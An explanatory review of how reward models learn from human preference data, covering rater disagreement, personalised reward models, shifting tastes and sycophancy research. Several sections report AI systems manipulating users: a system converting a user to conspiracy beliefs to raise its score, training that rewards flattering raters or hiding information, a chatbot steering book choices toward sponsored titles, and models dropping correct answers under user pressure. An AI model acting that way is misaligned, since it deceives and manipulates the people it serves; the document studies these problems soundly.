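Shirali and colleagues show what can be done with different amounts of information, mainly in direct preference optimisation, which trains a chatbot on raters' comparisons without a separate reward model.

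- **Two comparisons by the same person:** If developers know only that one rater made both choices, they can estimate how much raters' preferences vary and partly correct the result.
- **A comparison by every type of user:** If someone of each type judges every pair, developers can find the best average outcome. But when there are more than three types, any direct method that reliably does so has to discard all the pairs on which the types disagree.
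- **A reward model for each type:** Developers can use all the data if they first train separate reward models and then average their scores, but this costs more.

In a test with three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length text, standard reward models matched the true average 89.6 per cent of the time. Using feedback from all three types raised this to 93.9 per cent.

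Rankings of three or more outputs also help. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of these methods, reports a proof that developers can't identify the types of rater from separate pairwise choices and need such rankings to do so. For example, suppose that only a fifth of raters rank the poems A, C, B, and that the rest are spread evenly over all six possible orders. Every pair would split 60/40, as it did with two camps. But if each rater ranked all three poems, the developers would see six different orders instead of two.

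The developers could also ask raters to score each poem. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that a model fitted to such scores by ordinary regression does learn the average, so C would win. The developers would then have to trust that raters use the scale in the same way.

### Taste, ambiguity and error

How often disagreement comes from taste is partly an empirical question. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied two large datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several raters compared each pair of chatbot responses. Raters disagreed about which response was better for 39 per cent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2, leaving out cases in which every rater's preference was slight.

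The researchers developed a list of causes from 100 of these disagreements in each dataset. The table gives the share of disagreements to which they assigned each main cause. A disagreement could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100 per cent.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
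| Aesthetic taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical difficulty | 10% | 10% |
| A request with several reasonable readings | 20% | 22% |
| Different ways of refusing a request | 20% | 0% |
| Mistakes in the responses | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect raters' preferences, not carelessness. In their figures, errors explain only a minority of cases. But they inferred the causes by reading the responses, without asking the raters why they chose them. When three of the researchers classified the same examples separately, they agreed only moderately.

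The figures also don't show that most disagreements are about taste in the philosophers' sense. A rater may want a short answer because she is in a hurry, or a simple one because she has never studied physics. Two such raters could have the same taste but judge the responses for different purposes, like MacFarlane's drinkers who had the same wine with dessert and with steak. They might have agreed if the prompt had stated the purpose. Only the cases of aesthetic taste, and perhaps some of those about format, closely resemble Nora and Leo's dispute.

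Creative writing gives the clearest examples of such disputes. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), readers compared pairs of stories by leading AI models and agreed barely more often than chance. But not all of them were choosing at random, since one chose stories by models that reason before they write 70 to 80 per cent of the time on most criteria, while another preferred these models' stories overall only 37 per cent of the time. The paper explains this by saying that readers weighted the stories' qualities differently, as Ana and Ben did with bitterness and aroma. The pattern fits that explanation, though the paper treats it as only suggestive.

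Experts can disagree for principled reasons too. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (2026), experts disagreed when judging AI responses, and the paper attributes this to their different clinical philosophies, which averaging can't reconcile. Their disagreement is harder to call faultless than one about taste, because one way of treating a patient may work better.

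*TASTE* (2026), which presents designers' ratings of AI-made graphic designs, proposes a statistical test for opposed camps. The test looks for cycles, in which raters as a group prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If all the raters roughly share one ranking and make some random errors, cycles are rarer than chance would produce, but several camps with unrelated tastes can make them more common. But the test would miss the two camps in the poem example, because when more than half the raters share a ranking, the group's preferences follow that ranking and there is no cycle.

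Forcing raters to choose one response can also make them appear to disagree. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 20 people in Malaysia mark each of three responses to a prompt as acceptable or not. Three people judged the responses to each of 107 prompts, many about culture or religion. For 79 per cent of the prompts, at least two responses were each acceptable to at least two of the three raters. If forced to pick one, raters who accepted several responses might have picked different ones and seemed to disagree.

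The 79 per cent figure is close to what chance would produce. Participants accepted 65 per cent of all responses, and if each had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80 per cent of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support. The study shows that people often find several responses acceptable, but this figure is not evidence that they agree about which ones.

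### Pooled, personalised and distributional reward models

According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025), researchers at first discarded disagreement among raters as error, and some later used it to make their systems more accurate. Xu and colleagues think developers should now preserve it for its own sake, and they urge those who publish preference data to include every rater's answers. Publishing these would be useful whatever one thinks of disagreement, because nobody can recover individual choices from an average. Whether a reward model should preserve the disagreement depends on what caused it. For example, there is no reason to preserve a disagreement that arose because one rater missed an error in a sum.

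Ordinary pooled reward models preserve little of the disagreement among raters. When Zhang and colleagues tested several, the models scored one response clearly above the other about as often when raters were divided as when they agreed, even if the models had been trained on every rater's choice rather than the majority's. Padmakumar and colleagues found that a reward model's scores correlated less closely with people's preferences when a prompt had several good answers (0.57 across 106 response pairs) than when it had a single correct answer (0.80 across 44 pairs).

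The researchers tried to improve the model by requiring a wider gap between two scores when raters were likely to agree. Since they had only one rater's choice for most pairs, they asked a language model to judge each pair ten times and measured how lopsided its answers were. A 10–0 vote added 1 to the required gap, a 6–4 vote added 0.2, and a tie added nothing. The correlation for prompts with several good answers rose to 0.63. The method assumes that variation in a language model's answers resembles variation between people. They say the evidence for this is mixed.

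A distributional reward model gives each response a range of scores instead of a single one. One version predicts an average and a variance, so a poem that half the raters love and half hate can have the same average as a dull poem but a much larger variance. Zhang and colleagues measured how well models could pick out pairs of responses that divided raters, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance. Their pooled models scored between 0.44 and 0.49. Their distributional models scored higher, between 0.58 and 0.65, but would still misjudge many pairs. The version that predicts an average and a variance also predicted individual raters' choices as accurately as the pooled models did.

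Siththaranjan and colleagues used the spread of scores to make a reward model safer. They trained the model on choices by two groups of raters, one looking for helpful answers and the other for harmless ones. When someone tries to trick a chatbot into giving dangerous instructions, a compliant answer scores well on helpfulness but badly on harmlessness, and a pooled score can hide this conflict. The researchers gave more weight to the low end of the range of scores, which greatly reduced how often the model scored the dangerous answer higher.

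However, if the developers never ask the same rater twice, a wide spread of scores can come either from individual raters who waver or from camps with opposed views. A distributional model can therefore predict that a poem's scores will vary without showing whether the raters have different tastes.

Personalised reward models make the score depend on the user as well as the output. They suit contextualism and relativism best, because they can give A a high score for Nora and a low one for Leo. The main difficulty is a shortage of data. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) explains that a model trained only on one user's few comparisons will fit chance features of those comparisons as well as the user's taste, while a model shared by everybody misses individual differences. It proposes training a shared initial model that developers can adapt to each user with a few examples. *PerSPL* (2026) instead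 supplements each user's comparisons with a large pool of unjudged responses.

Existing reward models are not good at predicting individual taste. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tested a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), which chose the response that suited a particular user 66 to 75 per cent of the time, depending on the topic. A version nearly three times as large did slightly worse, at 63 to 67 per cent. Both did better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing, perhaps because users' preferences overlap with what people like in general.

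Personalising can also reward false answers, a risk it doesn't carry with sushi. If a user likes being told that a wrong dose is right, a reward model that has learned this will score the wrong answer highly. Shirali and colleagues note that a single policy may be preferable where a broadly accepted idea of truth or safety matters more than individual preferences. Developers can avoid rewarding false answers by personalising a chatbot's tone and style while judging its factual claims by a common standard. Coyne similarly recommends separating the qualities of an output and collecting feedback on each in the way that suits it.

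### Choices that reflect no prior preference

All these methods assume that raters have preferences for the reward model to learn. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this is often untrue. They draw on research into opinion surveys, in which many people answer questions they have no opinion about, and give a different answer when asked again months later. They sort raters' answers into four kinds:

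- **Non-attitudes:** the rater has no preference but answers because the task requires it.
- **Constructed preferences:** the rater forms a preference on the spot, influenced by whatever seems important at that moment.
- **Measurement artefacts:** the answer reflects a fault in the process, such as a confusing task or a careless reading.
- **Genuine preferences:** the answer reflects what the rater values or likes.

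In PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with chatbots, some people scored very similar material more than once on a 100-point scale. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of these 683 cases. One rater saw a chatbot reply to "Hello" with an ordinary greeting on three occasions and scored it 10, 50 and 100. Another gave scores of 87 and then 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

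The researchers classified 44 of the inconsistent cases in which the prompt and response were identical, and judged that 57 per cent were non-attitudes and 32 per cent were constructed preferences. These percentages cover only answers already known to be inconsistent, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are among all raters' answers. The classification also depended on whether the researchers thought the content gave anyone a reason for a preference. A greeting gives very little reason for one, but a user might have been more annoyed by it the third time.

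Inconsistent answers don't necessarily cancel out. In a second dataset, where people scored how harmful various requests were, the more inconsistent raters gave scores about 13 points lower on average. Removing them changed the majority's verdict for 18.6 per cent of requests. This does not show that the remaining raters were right. Someone who thinks everything is extremely harmful will be very consistent, because her scores have little room to vary.

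Judgments of taste give us reason not to assume that constructed preferences are a defect. Nobody has a preference between two goldfish poems before reading them, and a diner has no settled view of a dish she has never tried. Under MacFarlane's first-hand rule, she should form her verdict when she tastes it. Her response may still come from a long-standing disposition, such as a love of sour food. Ghafouri and colleagues likewise treat constructed preferences as carrying some information, unlike non-attitudes.

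Developers learn most from a rater's choice when she would make it again on another day, with the poems in the other order and the question worded slightly differently. If she changes her answer, she may have been guessing, she may have noticed something new, or, if months have passed, her taste may have changed. Developers can't tell which of these happened from the second answer alone.

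## Feedback from raters whose beliefs or tastes change

Developers need to know why a rater's answer changed. Suppose an AI system learns from Ben's verdicts on coffee and recommends coffees to him. His change of verdict looks the same whether Ana corrected his belief about the bitterness or bitterness came to bother him less. Ben knows that the next cup has bitterness 0.9 and aroma 0.6. If Ana only corrected his belief, his weight for bitterness is still −1, and his liking for this cup is −0.9 + 0.6 = −0.3. If his weight shifted to −0.2, his liking is −0.18 + 0.6 = 0.42. The system should therefore offer him this cup only if his taste has changed.

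A system can easily mistake a change in a rater's beliefs for a change in taste. Ben said "no" to the first coffee because he thought its bitterness was 0.8, when it was 0.3. If the system assumes he knew the true figure, it can explain his "no" only by giving him a bitterness weight below −2, since a milder dislike of so little bitterness would not have outweighed the aroma. When he changes his mind, the system will infer that he has become more tolerant of bitterness, although his weight was −1 throughout.

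Developers should also discard his old answer if he was misinformed, because he gave it believing the coffee was more bitter than it is. If his taste has changed, the old answer correctly recorded what he used to like and may still help predict what people with his former taste will enjoy.

A reward model's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how many of the raters' answers are out of date. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models after reversing some of the raters' choices. Reversing 10 per cent at random lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. But reversing the 30 per cent of choices where the two scores were closest nearly destroyed what the models learned, and did much more harm than reversing the 30 per cent where the scores were furthest apart. A rater whose taste is slowly changing will probably change her answers to close comparisons first, so a small change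 of taste could do more damage than one would expect from the number of affected answers.

### What choices leave open

We can tell the two explanations apart with one new cup of coffee only because we have assumed that Ben knows what is in it and calls a coffee delicious exactly when his liking is above zero. Without some assumptions like these, we couldn't tell them apart however much we observed. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a general result of this sort in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide the source of a person's behaviour into a reward function, which scores how much the person values each action, and a planner, which turns those values into actions. The planner includes the person's biases and anything else that can come between what they want and what they do.

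Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that an observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. Even then, any reward function fits the behaviour if we pair it with a suitable planner, because the planner can ignore the reward function and always produce that behaviour.

One might hope to rule out such explanations by choosing the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the explanation, and they find that three absurd accounts of Ben are about as simple as any account can be:

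- Ben values nothing and just behaves as he does.
- Ben values doing exactly what he does in each situation, and always does what he values most.
- Ben disvalues doing exactly what he does in each situation, and always does what he values least.

Any sensible account also has a reversed version of about the same length. Ben might love bitterness and reliably choose against his preferences, rather than dislike bitterness and choose accordingly. These results assume a programming language that can express such reversals briefly, as ordinary languages can. Armstrong and Mindermann also think the sensible account is more complicated than the absurd ones, but this is a conjecture, which they support with informal arguments.

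They conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or how sensibly they act. People must already share some of these assumptions, since they often agree on when someone else is being irrational.

Economists face a similar problem because, according to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), choices alone do not reveal both what people want and what they think will happen. Researchers who assume one may be able to infer the other. In one study, they assumed that professional tennis players want to win the game, and used the direction of their serves to infer how the players thought each serve would affect their chances. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) does the reverse, using both sets of choices from two simulated people with different beliefs about their surroundings to infer the goal they share. It assumes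 that each person judges an unfinished course of action partly by what she expects to follow. Such methods depend on their assumptions being roughly right, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out how far real behaviour can depart from several common assumptions before the conclusions become unreliable.

Developers can't take the goal for granted in matters of taste as they can in tennis. They can ask Ben how bitter he thinks the coffee is, correct him if he is wrong, and ask for his verdict again.

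Asking raters to explain their choices is less reliable. Wu had 50 people compare pairs of AI responses and justify their choices, but on some trials the page showed them the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it. The raters missed 91 per cent of the 200 swaps. One rater picked an answer about why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other answer for details that only it contained. Other raters gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so they may have remembered it without noticing the swap.

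People also seem to keep some of their preferences for years. In *PRISM-X* (2026), 92 per cent of participants agreed that their statement from two years earlier about how AI should behave still reflected their preferences. But the researchers showed them the old statement before asking, which may have encouraged agreement, since Wu's raters readily defended choices they had never made. Responses to particular things may be less steady. *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment* (2026) found that people's own aesthetic ratings varied over time by more than an AI system's error in predicting them. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether working conditions can alter a rater's state during a session and so distort her answers. Someone who rates a picture differently on another day may therefore not have learned anything or acquired a new taste.

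### What raters believe about the system

Raters can be wrong about the AI system they are helping to train as well as about its outputs. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a long detour. A rater who expects the finished car to drive perfectly will prefer the cliff road, and one who expects it to make mistakes will prefer the detour, though both may want the car to arrive quickly and safely.

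Dandekar and colleagues tested whether such beliefs affect real choices by randomly dividing raters into three groups. One group watched a video of a simulated car obeying the traffic laws and overtaking a slower car, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and the third saw no video. All the raters then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving. In each pair, one clip showed faster driving that could end badly if the car made a mistake, and the other showed slower, more cautious driving. The analysis included 46 people from each group.

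Raters who had seen the crashes favoured cautious driving more than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small (Cliff's delta = 0.31). If we picked one rater at random from each group, the one who had seen the crashes would be the more cautious about two times in three, ignoring ties. Neither group differed significantly from the raters who saw no video. Dandekar and colleagues used only answers that raters were extremely confident in, so the result may not hold for choices made with less confidence.

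One proposed version of the Bradley–Terry formula makes a clip's score depend on the rater's beliefs. It adds up how much better each action in the clip is than what the system would usually do, assuming the system then behaves as the rater expects. Later actions get less weight. Two raters who want the same outcome can therefore give the same clip different scores if they expect the system to behave differently.

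Raters' false expectations about an agent can make it perform worse after training. In a simulation, an agent had to reach a goal on a grid without falling off a cliff. When the agent always moved as intended, it averaged 7.92 points if the simulated raters knew this, but 3.47 if they thought half its moves were random. When half its moves really were random, it averaged −7.36 if the raters knew this and −8.45 if they thought it always moved as intended, because their overconfidence taught it to walk too close to the cliff.

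If the videos changed only what raters believed, developers can reduce the disagreement by giving everyone accurate information. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about the system's known limitations and showing them how the latest version behaves as training goes on. However, watching a crash might also make someone value caution more in any car. Experimenters could check this by asking the same raters about a different car that the raters know is reliable. If those who saw the crashes still preferred slower driving, the videos would have changed more than their beliefs about the first car.

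### Which preferences should count

A system that learns from people's approval can also get more of it by changing what they approve of. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget this and order fast food. It is unclear which request the assistant should follow, and even less clear in the case where the assistant had eased her worries about her health because this made her easier to satisfy.

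Carroll and colleagues represent such changes by letting the score for each action depend on the person's "cognitive state" at the time. In one example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob at first gives being shown them a score of −100, but seeing them makes him a believer, and he then gives it +100. If the system shows them to him three times, the total score is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. A system trained to maximise Bob's score at each moment will therefore convert him, although he would have objected beforehand.

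They compare eight ways of deciding whose scores should count. Each has a different weakness:

| Whose scores count | What this permits |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Changing her preferences whenever later approval outweighs her first objections |
| The person at the end | Changing her preferences by any means she approves of afterwards |
| The person at the start | Holding her to her old preferences, or even restoring them after she has changed her mind |
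| The person as she would have become without the system | Influence that she would have favoured anyway, but little help in improving on how she would have changed |
| The person at each moment, provided her preferences develop as they would have without the system | In many cases, nothing |
| The person at each moment, looking only one step ahead | Influence that pays off at once, such as clickbait |
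| One privileged version of her, such as the person she would be after ideal reflection | Whatever that version favours, once somebody has decided which version it is |
| Every version she could become | Only what all of them think at least as good as the system doing nothing, which is often nothing |

A system that counts only a person's original preferences can still have an incentive to change them. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but if he became one he would hate it. A system that serves his original ambition will encourage him to become a poet, which changes his preferences, and will then keep him writing poetry however unhappy he is. Similarly, acting on the preferences a person would have after ideal reflection may lead her away from those preferences.

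Carroll and colleagues think standard RLHF is closest to using the preferences a person ends up with, because raters judge an output after reading it. Training can then reward the system for flattering raters or hiding information from them.

The "cognitive state" in this model includes beliefs, preferences and emotions. This keeps the mathematics general, but it doesn't separate changes in belief from changes in taste, and that difference matters for deciding whose scores should count. If the conspiracy theories are false, Bob's later approval rests on an error, and developers have a reason to give it less weight. Now suppose the system serves him bitter coffee until he loves it, and his scores change in exactly the same way. Bob need not have been mistaken about the coffee at either time, so his earlier and later selves disagree much as Nora and Leo do. Carroll and colleagues note that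 a different story with the same numbers can make the influence seem desirable.

When Bob's taste changes, developers therefore need some other reason to prefer one of the two Bobs. They might ask whether he agreed to the change in advance, or whether the system concealed what it was doing. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending their model so that people can express preferences about how their preferences change. Even for beliefs, checking for truth is not enough, because a system could mislead Bob by telling him only the truths that serve its objective.

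### Do AI systems change what people like?

Several experiments show that AI systems can change what people say and choose, but there is much less evidence on whether they change what people like. Most of the relevant experiments are about opinions. *Because You Watched*, an article on streaming services, says that the effect of recommender systems on aesthetic choice is largely unstudied.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), people wrote about whether social media is good for society, some with a writing assistant that favoured one side. The assistant affected both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. A later experiment on standardised testing, described in PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, tested whether the information alone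 was responsible by having some people read a list of the AI's arguments without using the assistant. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) reports that the interactive assistant moved attitudes more than the same suggestions did as static text.

These effects can outlast the conversation, though they shrink. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36 to 42 per cent of the immediate effect on people's political opinions remained after a month. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), an average effect of 12.9 points fell to 1.9 after five to ten months. In a separate study of charitable giving, AI persuasion had no detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that a persuasive chatbot's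 effect on moral judgements was still present after two weeks, but the study was small and the two-week result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.043).

A chatbot may also affect which values people have in mind without changing the values themselves. Rahman and colleagues asked 200 adults in the United States to advise people facing real dilemmas. Some first discussed a dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which were told not to recommend a decision, while others read fixed AI-written considerations. Those who had a conversation then gave personal interests more weight relative to social ones, by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. The difference had nearly disappeared by the next dilemma, which they considered without AI. Like the effect of group ratings on students' judgements of faces, this effect was too brief to count as a new disposition.

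Book choices come closer to taste. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) randomly marked a fifth of the e-books in a catalogue as sponsored and let 2,012 frequent readers choose one to receive. Readers chose a sponsored book 22.4 per cent of the time when they used an ordinary search page that ranked these books near the top, and 61.2 per cent of the time when they used a chatbot instructed to promote them.

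Participants could then keep their book or exchange it for one dollar. Between 30 and 39 per cent kept it in each condition, and the differences were not significant. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbot had given people real interest in the books and not just pushed them into a choice. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let people decide again. The proportion keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the conditions where the chatbot had tried to persuade them, and by a non-significant 1.2 points on the search page.

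The dollar test measured how much people wanted a book they had not yet read. They may have believed what the chatbot told them about it, as a diner might order fried rattlesnake because a friend recommends it. The experiment does not show that their taste in books changed. To show that, the researchers would have needed to find out whether people enjoyed the book and what they chose next time without the chatbot.

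The same doubt applies to preferences for AI. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had shared their emotions with an AI were more likely to choose an AI over a human for a later conversation. They may have acquired a taste for such conversations or discovered that the AI was better than they expected. Participants made the new choice immediately, so the researchers designed a month-long study with OpenAI to see how daily use affects preferences.

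Behaviour can change even when the belief expected to explain it does not. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), 201 people faced the same choice five times while an AI tried to predict what they would choose. Its predictions followed a fixed policy, but their accuracy rose from 50.7 to 59.2 per cent because people's choices moved towards them. People's confidence in the AI's accuracy did not change. If a recommender's predictions came true in the same way, its developers might think it had learned its users' tastes when the users had only begun to choose what it predicted.

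None of these experiments shows that an AI system has given anyone a lasting new taste, but they were not designed to rule it out. In a better test, a system would recommend an unfamiliar kind of music for several weeks. Months later, people would rate new pieces of the same kind without recommendations. A comparison group would need to hear the same music without the AI's praise, because hearing music repeatedly can by itself change how much people like it.

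### When a model agrees with its user

Feedback can also change the AI system being rated. People tend to give higher ratings to responses that agree with them, so training on their ratings can teach a chatbot to endorse their mistakes, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. A person who gives in during an argument may have changed his mind or may only want to keep the peace. Similarly, when a chatbot abandons a correct answer, its internal representation of the answer may have changed, or only its response.

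Wu's results suggest that often only a rater's answer changes, not its beliefs or tastes. Fifteen language models each chose the better of two responses, and Wu then calmly told them that they had chosen the other one. Nine of the models accepted this at most 1.5 per cent of the time. But when Wu described their choice correctly and explicitly pressed them to change it, they gave way in a median of 91.4 per cent of cases. Wu concludes that the models were complying, because they could still retrieve their original choice, but that choice was in the text of the conversation. When Wu removed one model's written reasoning for its choice, the model accepted a false report of that choice 51.7 per cent of the time, up from 1.5 per cent. So a model's ability to correct a false report may show only that it can compare two pieces of text, not that it has kept its original preference.

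Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found evidence that models may be treating a user's answer as evidence rather than merely accommodating the user. They gave four leading models factual questions along with a user's mistaken answer, and told the model either that the user would see its response or that only a private grader would. If the model were merely accommodating the user, it should have agreed less in private, but the user's mistake had a similar effect in both conditions. The models also gave more weight to sources that seemed more reliable, and when a reliable source contradicted the user, they more often agreed with the source.

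Shapira and colleagues conclude that sycophancy is partly a fault in the useful process by which a model revises its answers in light of new information. The private grader provides limited evidence for this. In both conditions, the model's instructions said that its score depended only on getting the facts right, which may have removed much of the incentive to please anyone. A habit of agreement learned in training could also persist when the user can't see the answer.

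The researchers also tested the explanation inside two smaller models. They found 1,000 weights, out of billions, that contributed to agreement with users' mistakes, and set them to zero. The models then agreed with such mistakes less often, but they also became less responsive to correct information from reliable sources. Their general abilities hardly changed. The researchers also searched for 1,000 weights that contributed to updating from reliable sources, and about a third were the same as in the first search. By comparison, repeating the first search with different examples gave an overlap of 70 to 85 per cent, so the two processes share some weights but not all.

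A language model processes a question through a series of layers, and *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) estimates which answer the model would give if it stopped at each one. When the question includes a user's mistaken opinion, a strong preference for the correct answer never forms, and the effect of the opinion appears in the middle to late layers. This counts against the idea that the model first settles on the correct answer and then replaces it at the last moment to be polite. But the method only measures which answer the model is ready to give, so the model could still contain information about the correct answer that doesn't affect that choice.

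All of this is easier to study with facts than with taste. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) calls agreement genuine when the user's claim is correct, as when both user and model say that 18 − 12 is 6. But even in arithmetic, a model that always echoed the user would seem to agree genuinely whenever the user was right. If the user says sushi is delicious, there is no agreed answer to check the model's agreement against. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) therefore defines sycophancy about opinions as a shift from a neutral position to endorsing the user's view. Findings about facts may not apply to opinions, since Shapira and colleagues found no consistent evidence that sycophancy about facts shares a mechanism with excessive praise or excessive validation of users' personal and moral judgements.

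The comparison with human belief is weak in other ways too. If Leo changes his mind about sushi, he normally takes his new opinion into his next conversation. A user's remark changes a model's answer within one conversation but doesn't change its weights, so the model will usually give its old answer to the next user. Training does change the weights, but these experiments mostly examined models that had already been trained. To find out what feedback had changed, researchers would need to compare the same model before and after training on it, and test whether its answers to related questions and its behavior on tasks change accordingly.

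Researchers can examine and alter a model's internal workings far more freely than a person's. But they still need assumptions about which internal states count as its beliefs, and Shapira and colleagues accept that they can't directly establish what a model "thinks" beyond its output. Sushi raises a further difficulty because a chatbot has never tasted any. Under MacFarlane's first-hand rule, it can't properly call sushi delicious on its own behalf, though it can predict whether people will enjoy it, as Sam did for his cat. If a user persuades it to call sushi revolting, its prediction may have changed, or only its response, but these experiments give no reason to think it liked sushi before.
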